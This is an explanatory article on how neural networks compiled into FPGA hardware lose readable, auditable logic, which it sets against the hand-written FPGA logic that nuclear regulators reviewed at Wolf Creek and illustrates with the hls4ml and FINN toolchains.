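# Neural networks compiled into FPGA hardware and the loss of readable program logic in safety-critical systems

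## What an FPGA is, and what readable source does for safety

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the user sets after manufacture. The user loads a file that determines what each of the chip's small logic elements computes and how the elements connect. Satellites, aircraft and nuclear power plants contain FPGAs, and over the past decade or so engineers have also used them to run neural networks, which are mathematical functions that a computer has fitted to examples. One method produces a compiled network, which is a trained network turned into its own circuit, with the learned numbers fixed in the logic or in memory on the chip.

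Compiled networks pose a problem for safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people. Engineers, auditors and certification authorities usually work from a system's source code, which they can read line by line. A compiled network has no text that serves this purpose. Its decision rules came from training, so nobody wrote them down, and software generated its circuit without laying it out for a human reader. These two problems need different remedies.

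### How an FPGA works

The basic logic element of an FPGA is the look-up table (LUT), a small memory that holds a truth table. A LUT with *n* inputs can encode any Boolean function of those inputs, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains, because it stores the function's value for every combination of them, which takes 2ⁿ bits. Suppose a safety system must act when at least two of three sensors report danger. A three-input LUT can implement this rule by storing eight bits (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1), one for each combination of readings from 000 to 111. The sensor signals form an address, and the LUT outputs the bit stored there. If an engineer changes the contents to 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, the system acts when any sensor reports danger.

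LUTs usually come paired with registers, also called flip-flops. A register stores one bit and takes a new value on the tick of a clock. A circuit without registers is combinational, meaning its output depends only on its present inputs. Adding registers makes it sequential, so its output can also depend on earlier inputs.

Wiring channels run between the logic elements and meet at switchboxes. The textbook *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018) describes how configuration bits connect each element to the channel beside it or disconnect it, and how switches in the switchboxes join one channel to the next. The larger chips contain millions of logic elements, along with ready-made blocks for functions that LUTs perform inefficiently, chiefly on-chip memory and arithmetic. In Xilinx's UltraScale+ family, the arithmetic block can compute *w·i + b* on binary numbers of up to 18, 27 and 48 bits.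 *Implementation of high-performance, sub-microsecond deep neural networks on FPGAs for trigger applications* (2019) calls this the most important operation for neural networks.

FPGAs differ in how they store their configuration. *Application of Field Programmable Gate Arrays in Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2016), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, distinguishes three technologies. Static memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and a power glitch can alter them. Flash memory keeps its contents without power and can be rewritten. In an antifuse chip, a high current makes permanent connections between wires, so a new design needs a new chip.

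### From requirement to bitstream

Engineers describe the circuit they want in a hardware description language (HDL), usually Verilog or VHDL. Although HDL source looks like a computer program, it describes pieces of hardware that all operate at once, whereas a processor executes a program one instruction after another. Workshop slides by Wu (2018), *Fast inference of jet substructure classifiers with FPGAs*, show the same eight-bit counter in Verilog and in the programming language C. In the Verilog version, on each clock tick, the counter returns to zero if the reset signal is on and otherwise goes up by one. The C version only adds one to a variable, with no clock or reset. High-level synthesis (HLS), which automatically translates C-like code into HDL source, has to supply the timing that the C code leaves out.

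*Review Guidelines for Field-Programmable Gate Arrays in Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems*, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2010, describes the usual design process. The process starts with a requirement in ordinary language, for instance that a valve must close when pressure passes a limit. Designers divide the task into blocks and write source for each in a hardware description language (HDL). Most write at the register-transfer level (RTL), specifying which values pass between registers and what operations they undergo on the way. A synthesis tool translates this source into a netlist, a list of logic elements and the connections between them. A place-and-route tool then assigns each element to a physical position on the chip and finds wires to join them. Finally, the chip vendor's software generates the bitstream, the binary file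 that configures the FPGA.

Each step from source to bitstream leaves less for a person to read. In HDL source, the vote among three sensors can be a line that names the sensors, under a comment explaining why the vote is there. In the netlist, it may be a LUT with the contents E8, the vote's eight-bit truth table in hexadecimal. In the bitstream, it is a handful of bits among millions.

Synthesis tools also rewrite the design to make the circuit smaller or faster while keeping the same logical behaviour. The foreword to the NRC guide mentions several projects in which engineers misused the tools or the tools removed redundancy that the design needed. A designer may include three copies of a circuit so that two remain if one breaks. While all three work, one copy alone would give the same output, so a tool that saves space may merge them. The NRC therefore advises engineers to simulate the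 design with the same test inputs after writing the source, after synthesis and after layout, and to explain any difference in the results.

### Neural networks and quantisation

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products together with a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. In Wu's notation, somewhat simplified, a whole layer is

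*x*ₘ = *g*ₘ(*W*ₘ*x*ₘ₋₁ + *b*ₘ),

where *x*ₘ₋₁ is the list of outputs from the layer before, *W*ₘ the table of weights, *b*ₘ the biases and *g*ₘ the activation function. Wu's example sorts jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of a high-energy collision, into five types on the basis of 16 measured quantities. It has layers of 64, 32, 32 and 5 neurons, which makes 1,024 + 2,048 + 1,024 + 160 = 4,256 weights. That is tiny by present standards.

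An optimisation program sets those weights during training. A loss function measures how far the network's answers on a set of examples are from the right ones, and the program changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. People choose the examples, the loss function, and the number and size of the layers, but not the weights. A single weight seldom corresponds to anything a domain expert would recognise as a rule.

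Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take up a lot of space on an FPGA. Quantisation replaces them with numbers of fewer bits. One of Wu's examples is a 14-bit format with four bits before the binary point, which covers values from −8 to just under 8 in steps of 1/1024. Lower precision saves memory but can reduce accuracy. *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (Forcha, Kajekusumadhar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes quantisation during training, when the weights can still adapt to the coarser numbers, from quantisation afterwards, which is simpler but typically loses more accuracy. A network quantised after training differs slightly from the one that was trained, and the two may give different answers on some inputs.

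### Why designers put networks on FPGAs

The most obvious reason to use an FPGA is speed. At the CMS detector of the European particle physics laboratory CERN, data arrive at 40 million events a second, and a first filter has to discard nearly all of them immediately. This filter runs on FPGAs and, according to Wu, takes about 4 microseconds to decide. The second filter runs as software on ordinary processors and takes on the order of 100 milliseconds, so software of that kind could not replace the first filter. A circuit is fast because it does many multiplications at the same time, each in its own piece of hardware.

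For safety engineers, predictable timing may matter more than speed. A simple FPGA design has no operating system, which, according to the IAEA, eliminates problems with task scheduling, processor overload, interrupts and infinite loops. The number of clock cycles between input and output can then be fixed by the circuit. Some FPGA designs include a processor with its own operating system, and these lose much of this advantage.

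FPGAs are widely said to save power, and they may well do so in most of these uses, but few studies have measured the saving in a way that allows comparison. Of the 25 studies of compressed networks on FPGAs that Forcha and colleagues reviewed, only two reported energy efficiency against a common graphics processor (GPU) baseline. *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (Taka, 2026) gives the usual reason to expect high energy efficiency, which is that designers can tailor an FPGA's number formats and data paths to one network, while GPUs and custom chips fix both at design time.

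### Five jobs of readable source

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Testing can rarely supply all of that evidence. A circuit with 20 one-bit inputs and 40 one-bit registers has up to 2⁶⁰ combinations of input and internal state, and trying them all at 100 million tests a second would take about 365 years. The NRC regards complete testing as feasible only for purely combinational designs with no more than 20 or so inputs. For all other designs, it wants reviewers to examine the whole development process, and much of that examination consists of reading.

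In aviation, the rigour expected in development depends on the design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one acceptable way for hardware makers to comply with the agency's rules. It covers levels A to C and sets the most objectives for A and B.

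Most safety cases start with tracing, which means showing which part of the design meets each requirement and explaining any part that meets none. At levels A and B, the FAA expects the applicant to review the links between the requirements and the detailed design, which for digital logic is the HDL source. The NRC advises designers to divide the circuit into blocks that match the requirements and to keep the same division in the source. A neural network can't be traced in as much detail. If the requirement is to detect other aircraft, an engineer can point to the network as a whole, but not to the weights that handle small aircraft against cloud.

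Most of the rules on coding style exist to help a second person review the code. The NRC wants source code to have named states such as INIT, SLOW and FAST instead of the codes 00, 01 and 10, a hierarchy of small modules instead of one long file, and comments on critical lines. It also discourages using ready-made blocks from outside suppliers in safety-critical designs, partly because their internals have "very limited transparency". A reviewer who knows what a line is meant to do can notice if it does something else. Reviewers can't check a table of 4,256 weights this way, however neat its layout, because no weight has a stated purpose to compare it with.

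Readable source also lets engineers measure how much of a design their tests have exercised. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) suggests four criteria for HDL source. Tests should exercise every statement, every branch in each direction, every condition, and every state and transition of each state machine (a circuit that steps through a fixed set of modes). Gaps in coverage point to logic that the tests missed or that no requirement calls for. The FAA cautions that coverage does not show whether the tests of the requirements are complete. Coverage is even less informative for a network, because a layer is almost entirely multiplication and addition, without branches, so nearly any input reaches every statement. ReLU adds one two-way choice per neuron, but a modest set of inputs will usually exercise most of those too. A network can therefore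 reach high coverage after a short test run without engineers becoming any more certain of how it behaves on untested inputs.

Readable source also helps engineers work out what else a change affects. In a modular design, they can follow the signals out of the changed block, see which other blocks use them, and concentrate the new analysis there. They still have to retest, and the NRC asks for regression tests at every level after any change to a description. They also need good records. The FAA recommends an index of every source file, script and tool version, together with instructions for building the configuration file, so that engineers can later rebuild, re-verify or modify the device. Engineers can keep equally good records for a network, but they can't confine a change to one part of it in the same way. Retraining on a few more examples can change all the weights at once, and then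 engineers can't safely assume that any part of the function is unaffected.

Finally, readable source helps investigators find the cause of a failure. If they have the recorded inputs, they can replay them in simulation, find the first signal with a wrong value, and trace it to the line that produced it. They can then check whether that line departs from the requirement or the requirement was wrong. They can also replay inputs through a network and see every intermediate sum, but there may be no faulty line to find, because every multiplication can be correct and the answer still wrong. The usual fix is to retrain the network on more or better data, which brings back the earlier difficulty about changes.

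### Learned opacity and implementation opacity

Almost all the problems in those five jobs arise because training produced the function, and they would arise on any computer. Learned opacity is the difficulty of explaining why a trained function behaves as it does, whatever hardware it runs on. Implementation opacity is the difficulty of seeing what a generated circuit computes and whether it matches its source.

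Aviation engineers already make a similar distinction. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the Swiss company Daedalean, says that in machine learning, data and code together determine the function, instead of code alone. In the report's development process, engineers evaluate the model after training, implement it on the target hardware, and verify it again there, because the move to new hardware can invalidate guarantees that held for the trained model.

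The two kinds of opacity are independent, as a comparison of four sorts of system makes clear.

| | Runs as software | Built as a circuit on an FPGA |
|---|---|---|
| **People wrote the function** | Hand-written software: readable decision rules in a readable program | Hand-written FPGA logic: readable decision rules in readable HDL source, from which tools generate the netlist and bitstream |
| **Training produced the function** | Network run as software: learned opacity, but a readable program and a list of weights | Compiled network: learned opacity and implementation opacity |

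Specialists disagree somewhat about how simple hand-written FPGA logic is. Arndt (2015), in *Technical guidance for the review of field programmable gate arrays*, credits FPGAs with "simple and transparent internal structures" and considers their logic normally much easier to verify than software. The foreword to the NRC guide describes the belief that FPGAs are inherently simpler and safer than microprocessors as a common misunderstanding, and calls them "fundamentally complex software designs implemented by hardware engineers". Both views can be right, because complexity depends so much on the size of the design. The NRC puts a typical nuclear control function at a few thousand logic elements, which a patient reviewer can work through, but a design that fills a large modern chip is much harder to review.

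Implementation opacity can also occur without machine learning. Designers sometimes write a function in C, Matlab or the graphical language LabVIEW and use a code generator to produce the HDL source. Although people chose every rule in such a design, the NRC doubts that the method suits safety-critical work, because the generated source may be hard to read and to trace back to the requirements.

When a neural network runs as software, the program that executes it can be quite short. It fetches weights, multiplies, adds, applies the activation function and goes on to the next layer, and a competent programmer can review it in an afternoon. The weights sit in a file, which anyone with a copy of the trained model can check number by number. Neither the program nor the weights contain readable decision rules that would explain why the network mistook, say, a shadow for a runway. Compiling the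 network into a circuit therefore doesn't remove any such rules, but it does remove the short program and the separate list of weights. Network compilers such as hls4ml generate the HDL source, or C-like code for an HLS tool, and synthesis can then fold fixed weights into the surrounding logic. For example, a multiplication by zero disappears, and a multiplication by two becomes a shift in the wiring. A particular weight may therefore no longer exist as a separate item that an auditor could find in the finished netlist.

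Ordinary software is also compiled, and hardly anyone reads the resulting machine code, so implementation opacity is a matter of degree in both software and FPGA hardware. Software for running networks can itself be large and heavily optimised, which turns an afternoon's review into a long project. But the author of a conventional program has readable source one step above the machine code, and can check one against the other. In a compiled network, the nearest text above the netlist is often generated as well, and above that is the trained model, which is exact but does not explain how the network reaches its outputs.

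Reducing one kind of opacity therefore does not reduce the other. A machine-checked proof that a circuit computes exactly what the trained model computes would remove most of the doubt about the implementation, but the model might still fail to detect an aircraft at dusk. Similarly, a full account of how the model recognises aircraft would not rule out a synthesis fault that puts a different function on the chip.

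## Hand-written FPGA logic in nuclear plant protection

Protection systems in nuclear power plants detect dangerous conditions and respond automatically, for example by shutting down the reactor or closing valves. Some now run on FPGAs with hand-written logic. Like compiled neural networks, these are fixed circuits, but they involve no learning, so comparing the two helps to separate problems caused by hardware from problems caused by training.

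### Why the nuclear industry turned to FPGAs

Most plants from the 1960s and 1970s started with analogue controls. The industry began to replace these with computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but according to the IAEA, the complexity of the software made verification slow and expensive. Microprocessors also have short product lives, so spare parts can become scarce long before a plant closes. Ranta's *The current state of FPGA technology in the nuclear domain* also attributes the interest in FPGAs to ageing equipment and to software-based systems that seemed too complex to evaluate for safety.

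Protection functions are usually simple. The IAEA says most critical ones process a limited number of signals and have tens of milliseconds or longer to respond. Engineers can build just those functions on an FPGA, without an operating system or the unused features of a general-purpose processor, so reviewers have less to examine.

FPGAs also make it easier to separate functions. A microprocessor typically works through a loop, reading sensors, comparing the readings with limits, sending messages and running self-tests in turn. According to the NRC's *Wolf Creek Generating Station* (2009), an unplanned interruption anywhere in this loop stops all of it. On an FPGA, each function can have its own logic elements and run at the same time as the others. If no signal passes from the self-test to the protection logic, a faulty self-test should not delay a shutdown.

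When a chip goes out of production, engineers can also synthesise the same HDL source for a newer one, since only synthesis and place-and-route depend on the particular chip. The IAEA warns, however, that elaborate self-tests and built-in processors can take away much of an FPGA's simplicity.

### The valve controls at Wolf Creek

In March 2007, the operator of Wolf Creek, a single-reactor plant in Kansas, applied to replace the electronics that control its steam and feedwater isolation valves. The NRC described the proposal as the first use of an FPGA in a safety-related application in nuclear power plants, and approved it on 31 March 2009. The original application contained little information about the FPGA. The operator sent 25 supplementary letters and NRC staff carried out two on-site audits before the reviewers were satisfied.

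The plant has four steam generators, in which heat from the reactor turns water into steam. Each has one valve on its steam line and another on its feedwater line, and closing them isolates the safety-related part of the steam and feedwater systems from the rest. A separate protection system determines when the valves must close. The FPGA controls only carry out its commands, so they are simpler than a system that evaluates sensor readings. Two independent sets of controls serve every valve. Either set can close a valve, but both must act together to open one.

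The controls use the Advanced Logic System, a set of circuit boards from CS Innovations. Every 10 milliseconds, the main board collects the inputs, applies the logic and updates the outputs. The order to close arrives through four relay contacts, and the logic acts on it if at least two of them signal it.

In a simplified diagram, the NRC shows the logic for one valve as a state machine with three states. In "Keep Open", the valve stays open until the vote succeeds or an operator commands it to close. The logic then enters "Closing" and stays there for 60 seconds so the valve can finish moving. Finally, the logic enters "Keep Closed" and stays there until an operator commands the valve to open.

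An engineer could check every case of this simplified logic by hand. Four relay contacts, three operator switches (open, close and close all) and a timer make eight on-off signals, which have 2⁸ = 256 combinations. With three states, that gives 256 × 3 = 768 cases. The finished boards are more complex because they also handle resets, maintenance, self-tests and communication with one another.

### What the reviewers read

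The NRC reviewed the HDL source much as it would have reviewed software, because programmers can make mistakes in either. It asked for development plans, requirements, design descriptions, test reports and records of changes. The plant's operator treats the boards as ordinary hardware. Its technicians replace a failed board and send it back to CS Innovations, and the operator has agreed not to keep reprogramming tools at the plant.

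Much of the review consisted of tracing individual requirements through the project. In May 2008, NRC staff visited CS Innovations and picked a sample of requirements. They found the relevant HDL source using a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to its documents, source and tests. They read the source line by line, then checked whether the corresponding test showed that the system met the requirement. They also asked the company's engineers to run some tests.

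At the time, the NRC had no coding standard for HDL, so the staff based their acceptance of the source on "the ability to understand and follow the listing". Detailed advice on names, modules and comments came a year later, in the 2010 NRC guide.

Reading the source also helped with security. CS Innovations' procedures required a line-by-line review of the HDL source. The NRC concluded that this review and its own audit were enough to show that the source contained no unwanted or malicious logic.

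The logic was also tested, using inputs and expected results written by people outside the design team. Two separate test set-ups ran these tests on different simulators. CS Innovations had predicted a worst-case response time of 86 milliseconds, but 13 later test runs on the hardware averaged 89.75 milliseconds. The slowest took 96.80 milliseconds, still within the plant's limit of 100.

CS Innovations was a small company whose president led the verification team, and the NRC did not consider that team independent enough to rely on alone. The NRC accepted the overall verification effort because the plant's operator had hired an outside firm, Baseline Engineering, to verify the system separately.

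The NRC agreed that only hardware failures counted in the reliability calculation. It reasoned that no software runs while the system performs its safety function, and that verification and testing had already dealt with errors in the logic. On that basis, the operator calculated a reliability and availability of 99.958 percent.

### Tool errors and shared faults

A faulty design tool can turn correct source code into a wrong circuit. The NRC did not regard the tools as qualified to safety standards because their full verification records were not available. It accepted their use because engineers simulated the design after synthesis and again after place-and-route, then tested the programmed boards. It expected these checks to expose any error a tool had introduced.

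The NRC was also concerned about common-cause failure, in which one fault disables every redundant channel. Redundant channels help when a component wears out, but channels with the same design also have the same design errors. In the Advanced Logic System, each FPGA that handles safety signals therefore contains two versions of the logic, called cores. Engineers synthesised both from the same HDL source with different settings, such as how the circuit encodes its states. Another circuit compares the cores' outputs. If they differ, the board reports a fault, sets its outputs to a predefined safe state and stops.

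The verification team compared the cores' netlists as circuit diagrams to confirm that the cores differed. NRC staff made the same comparison for selected functions in December 2008. The design was small enough that even its netlist was partly readable, and the staff had traced some signals through the diagrams during the earlier audit.

The two cores protect against synthesis errors much better than against mistakes in the source. If a designer had written the vote as three out of four instead of two out of four, both cores would have contained the mistake and comparing them would not have revealed it. The NRC considered the arrangement sufficient, partly because the logic was simple. For more complex uses, such as a system that reads sensors and decides whether to shut down the reactor, it suggested that each core might need a separately developed HDL source.

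### The international standard, IEC 62566

Three years after the Wolf Creek approval, the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 62566 (2012), a nuclear industry standard for HDL-programmed devices, meaning FPGAs and similar chips. It applies to category A functions, the most important for safety. A second part, IEC 62566-2 (2020), covers categories B and C.

IEC 62566 covers a device from specification to operation, much as DO-254 does for aircraft electronics. It has clauses on the requirements specification, the acceptance of blank chips and ready-made blocks, design, verification, integration into the wider system, validation, later modification and software tools. According to the overview of the German edition from the standards body DIN (2015), electronic systems that a plant needs in an emergency must be fully validated and qualified before they go into operation.

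According to the IAEA, engineers verify the result of each stage before relying on it in the next. They can do some of this by mathematical proof. If engineers state a required property in a formal language, a tool can check whether the source satisfies it, and other techniques can show that the netlist is consistent with the source. All these checks compare the design with something people wrote beforehand.

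### Which arguments carry over to compiled networks

People could still inspect the Wolf Creek logic after it moved into hardware. The HDL source was written by hand, and others could follow it and trace its parts to requirements. A compiled neural network runs on the same kind of chip and keeps some of the same advantages, such as predictable timing without an operating system.

Few useful neural networks are small enough to test completely. The simplified valve logic has only 768 cases, but even Wu's small jet classifier has 16 inputs of 14 bits each, which gives 2²²⁴, or about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷, possible combinations. Engineers could still completely test a network with only a few one-bit inputs.

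The Wolf Creek audit's method also fails, because reviewers can't trace individual weights to requirements. For the same reason, they can't establish by reading the weights that the circuit does only what the requirements call for, or that nobody has tampered with it. A network may respond to some rare pattern in a way its developers never intended, and the weights responsible may look no different from the rest.

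Tests after synthesis and place-and-route are still useful for a neural network, but they show less than they did at Wolf Creek, where the tests checked the circuit against written requirements. Engineers can run the same inputs through the circuit and the trained model, and any difference beyond the expected rounding points to an implementation error. But if the expected results come from the trained model, a circuit that reproduces the model's mistakes will pass.

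This also undermines the reliability calculation. The NRC could exclude logic errors from the failure rate because reviewers had good reason to think the logic was correct. A trained network usually gives some wrong answers even when the hardware works perfectly, so a safety case would have to estimate how often that happens in the conditions of use.

Two differently synthesised cores would not help with those wrong answers, because both would contain the same weights. Training two networks separately would come closer to the independently developed source that the NRC suggested for complex systems. But networks trained on similar examples might well fail on the same inputs, and comparing their circuit diagrams would not reveal this.

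The NRC approved only particular versions of the boards and their logic. Later applicants can refer to its findings on these versions, but any new revision needs a review of the changes. If the source is hand-written, reviewers can start from the lines that differ. They usually have no such starting point with a retrained network, so they would have to assess the whole function again.

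## A trained network followed to the bitstream: hls4ml and FINN

People wrote the HDL source at Wolf Creek, but for a compiled neural network, software generates it from the trained model in several steps. Most of these steps remove information that a reader could have used. Two widely used open-source compilers are hls4ml, which began in particle physics, and FINN, from the chip maker AMD. hls4ml now has users outside physics, and Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues (*hls4ml*, 2025) mention applications in self-driving cars, heart monitoring and space exploration.

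### The example network

AXOL1TL is a small network that runs in the first filter of the CMS detector at CERN. It scores every particle collision by how unusual it is, and the filter keeps those with high scores. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) describes the version that ran in 2024.

The network has 57 inputs. Earlier circuits in the filter reconstruct the particles in each collision and pass on measurements of 19 objects: ten jets, four muons, four electrons or photons, and the missing momentum, which can indicate particles that escaped detection. *Anomaly Detection at the CMS Level-1 Trigger* (Zipper, 2023) describes each object with three numbers, a momentum and two angles. A diagram from the CMS Collaboration shows three layers of 28, 15 and 8 neurons. These layers have 57 × 28 + 28 × 15 + 15 × 8 = 2,136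 weights and 51 biases, one per neuron, for a total of 2,187 learned numbers.

These layers are only part of the network the physicists trained. The full network is an autoencoder, in which an encoder squeezes the inputs into a few numbers and a decoder tries to rebuild the inputs from them. Because it was trained mostly on ordinary collisions, it rebuilds those well and strange ones badly. The physicists removed the decoder to save time. The chip instead computes the score by summing the squares of the encoder's eight outputs, which Zipper reports works almost as well.

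### From trained model to generated C++

Four features that help a reader navigate a trained model disappear at different stages of its conversion to hardware. For a small network like AXOL1TL, this happens roughly as follows.

| Form | Layer names | Weights | Order of operations | Module boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Present | Full-precision numbers | Layer by layer | One unit per layer |
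| Quantised model | Present | Six-bit numbers | Layer by layer | One unit per layer |
| Intermediate graph | Present, unless layers merge | Numbers, some recalculated | Layer by layer | One node per layer or merged group |
| Generated C++ | Present as labels | Lists of numbers | Loops in the code | One function call per layer |
| HDL source | Traces in generated names | Mostly shifts and additions | Clock tick by clock tick | Modules set by the HLS tool |
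| Netlist | Traces at most | No separate items | Connections only | Blurred by optimisation |
| Bitstream | None | None | None | None |

CMS physicists train AXOL1TL with QKeras, a library for quantisation during training. Each weight becomes a six-bit number between −4 and 3.875, in steps of 1/8. Quantisation would round both 0.7312 and 0.69 to 0.75, the nearest permitted value, so the original weight cannot be recovered from the rounded one. This hardly matters to an auditor as long as the physicists evaluate the rounded network.

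Next, hls4ml reads the quantised model and builds a graph with one node for each layer. A node holds the layer's type, its weights, its number formats and its connections to other nodes. A series of optimisation passes then rewrites the graph, for instance by removing redundant operations or merging neighbouring layers. Many networks contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs to make training more stable. If the layer computes *z* = *Wx* + *b* and the normalisation computes *γ*(*z* − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*, a single layer can do both jobs with

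*W*′ = (*γ*/*σ*)*W* and *b*′ = (*γ*/*σ*)(*b* − *μ*) + *β*.

According to Schulte and colleagues, hls4ml can make this replacement when neither step is quantised. The merged weights then do not match any numbers in the trained model, but an auditor with the original file can recalculate them.

The compiler also sets details that the trained model does not specify, such as the width of the accumulator, the register or set of wires that holds a running sum. If the accumulator is too narrow, a large sum overflows and wraps round to a wrong value. Since version 1.2.0, hls4ml can derive all the widths of a fully quantised model so that the generated code matches the model bit for bit.

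hls4ml produces C++ by combining hand-written templates, one for each type of layer, and adding the weights. The short main program calls the layers in turn. An example in the *hls4ml tutorial* (2026) declares a list of 16 weights, followed by directives that make the HLS tool put the list in on-chip memory. The directives affect the hardware but not the arithmetic. A programmer can still read this code and find the weight of 0.75 in its list. This is the last form in which an auditor could comfortably check every weight against the trained model.

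### From C++ to bitstream

The hls4ml strategy setting determines what happens to the weights next. With the Latency strategy, the HLS tool builds each weight into its own multiplier circuit, then simplifies it. Johnson (2023), in *Evaluating the Quality of HLS4ML's Basic Neural Network Implementations on FPGAs*, gives the example of multiplying by 6, which becomes two shifts and an addition because 6*x* = 4*x* + 2*x*. The weight of 0.75 is 6/8, so multiplying by it similarly becomes *x*/2 + *x*/4. The shifts need only wiring, so the HDL source contains an addition in place of the number 0.75.

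A patient reader could work back from that addition to the weight. Doing this for the whole network is much harder, because the HLS tool also deletes multiplications by zero and reorders the others to meet timing. Reordering doesn't change a sum of whole numbers if the accumulator is wide enough, but the reader can no longer follow the C++ and the HDL source side by side.

The Resource strategy keeps the weights in on-chip memory blocks and feeds them to a smaller set of multipliers over several clock cycles. This is slower, but it suits networks too large for the Latency strategy. It also lets an auditor recover more, since the weights can in principle be read from the memory contents once the auditor has worked out how the tool arranged them. Larger compiled networks may therefore keep their weights in a more recognisable form than small ones, even though their behaviour is harder to understand.

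Another strategy, distributed arithmetic, replaces every multiplication with shifts and additions, then looks for sums that several neurons can share. If one neuron needs *x* + *y* and another needs 2*x* + 2*y* + *z*, the circuit can compute *x* + *y* once for both, using an adder that no longer belongs to either neuron. Sun's *Quantization and Deployment of Neural Networks on FPGAs* describes da4ml, a tool that does this. It first writes the network as a list of simple instructions, such as "shift and add", which an interpreter can run to reproduce the circuit's results exactly. An auditor could read any one of these instructions, but they don't explain what the network is doing any better than the weights do.

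Engineers have good reasons to choose the less readable forms. Schulte and colleagues compiled a jet classifier like Wu's twice, once with the Latency strategy and once with distributed arithmetic, which shares sums. Both versions were 76.9 percent accurate. The Latency version used 13,303 LUTs and 55 multiplier blocks, while the distributed arithmetic version used 11,978 LUTs and no multiplier blocks.

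Module boundaries also become less useful. By default, hls4ml turns the whole network into one HLS project and one large design. Users can now split the network at chosen layers and synthesise the parts separately, mainly to save time. This would also help an auditor test one layer on its own, but a layer is no easier to trace to a requirement than a single weight.

After synthesis, the AXOL1TL circuit uses 18,961 LUTs and 424 registers, but no multiplier blocks or block memory, according to the CMS Collaboration's resource figures. At six bits each, the network's weights would take up 12,816 bits, far more than 424 one-bit registers can hold. The weights must therefore be in the contents of the LUTs and the wiring between them, at an average of about nine LUTs per weight.

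After place-and-route, the bitstream records the chip's settings without any of the names. An auditor can no longer practically confirm that a chip contains a particular trained model by comparing weights. They could instead rebuild the bitstream from the archived model, using the same tool versions and settings, and compare the two files. This is one reason for the detailed build records that the FAA recommends.

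### A neuron that fits in one LUT

Recovering a neuron's weights from a circuit can be impossible, not just tedious. For example, suppose a neuron has three one-bit inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs 1 when 2*a* − *b* + *c* is at least 1.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | 2*a* − *b* + *c* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
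| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With *a* as the highest address bit, the outputs from the bottom row to the top are 11110010, or F2 in hexadecimal. One LUT with these contents can compute the neuron's output without multiplication or addition.

The logical rule *a* OR (*c* AND NOT *b*) gives the same table, and engineers may well find it easier to review than the weights. If *a* means high pressure, *c* high temperature and *b* that a maintenance switch is on, the neuron fires when the pressure is high, or when the temperature is high and the switch is off. Engineers can compare that condition with a written requirement.

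The weights 3, −1 and 1 give the same table, as do 3, −2 and 1, and 3, −2 and 2. If the weights can be any whole numbers, infinitely many sets work. Someone who has only the LUT can't tell which set came out of training, but they still know the neuron's complete function, because the LUT lists the output for every possible input.

### Why the short rule does not scale

A neuron's truth table doubles in size with each added input bit. Umuroğlu (2024), in *Co-Design for Efficient & Adaptive ML*, gives its size in bits as the number of output bits times 2 to the power of the number of input bits. The example neuron needs 1 × 2³ = 8 bits. A neuron with six two-bit inputs and a two-bit output needs 2 × 2¹² = 8,192 bits, which is still practical, and some networks trained as logic keep every neuron this small. Each neuron in AXOL1TL's first layer has 57 eight-bit inputs, or 456 input bits. Its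 truth table would have 2⁴⁵⁶ rows, about 10¹³⁷, so the tools have to build the neuron from adders.

Logical rules also grow with the number of inputs. A two-out-of-three sensor vote takes three terms: *a* AND *b*, or *a* AND *c*, or *b* AND *c*. A neuron that fires when at least six of 12 one-bit inputs are on needs 924 terms in this form, one for every group of six inputs. For at least 29 of 57 inputs, the number is about 1.5 × 10¹⁶. "At least 29 of 57" is a short description, but it works only because every input has the same weight. With unequal weights, the shortest exact description of a large neuron may be little shorter than the weighted sum itself, which the compiler has just broken up into shifts and additions.

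Even a short rule is useful only if its inputs mean something, as *a* in the example would if it stood for high pressure. The inputs to AXOL1TL's second layer are 28 unnamed 18-bit numbers, each of which can mix all 57 measurements from the first layer. A rule about these numbers would not tell a physicist what sort of collision gets a high score. AXOL1TL has only 51 neurons, and a network with thousands has more layers of unnamed quantities and more logic that several neurons share.

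### How FINN differs

FINN starts in a similar way. Engineers usually train a quantised network with a library called Brevitas and export it to QONNX, an exchange format that hls4ml can also read. FINN simplifies the graph, maps each operation to a hardware block and connects the blocks into a pipeline. Some blocks come from HLS and others from prepared HDL source. Because data stream between blocks through standard interfaces, an engineer can probably find the division between layers in the generated design, but the weights inside the blocks are no easier to interpret.

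Engineers tell FINN how many results per second they need, and it works out how much hardware each layer should have. Umuroğlu compares designs for a three-layer network that detects attacks in network traffic. A general-purpose, instruction-driven engine took 26 microseconds per result. A FINN design in which calculations shared hardware took 160 nanoseconds, and one with separate hardware for every connection took 18 nanoseconds. The 18-nanosecond design was also smaller, using about 10,000 LUTs and no block memory, compared with 44,000 LUTs and 166 memory blocks for the shared design. When every weight has its own circuit, the tools can simplify each circuit individually and leave out those for weights of zero. The FINN networks used two-bit numbers instead of eight-bit ones, and accuracy fell only from 92.3 to 91.9 percent.

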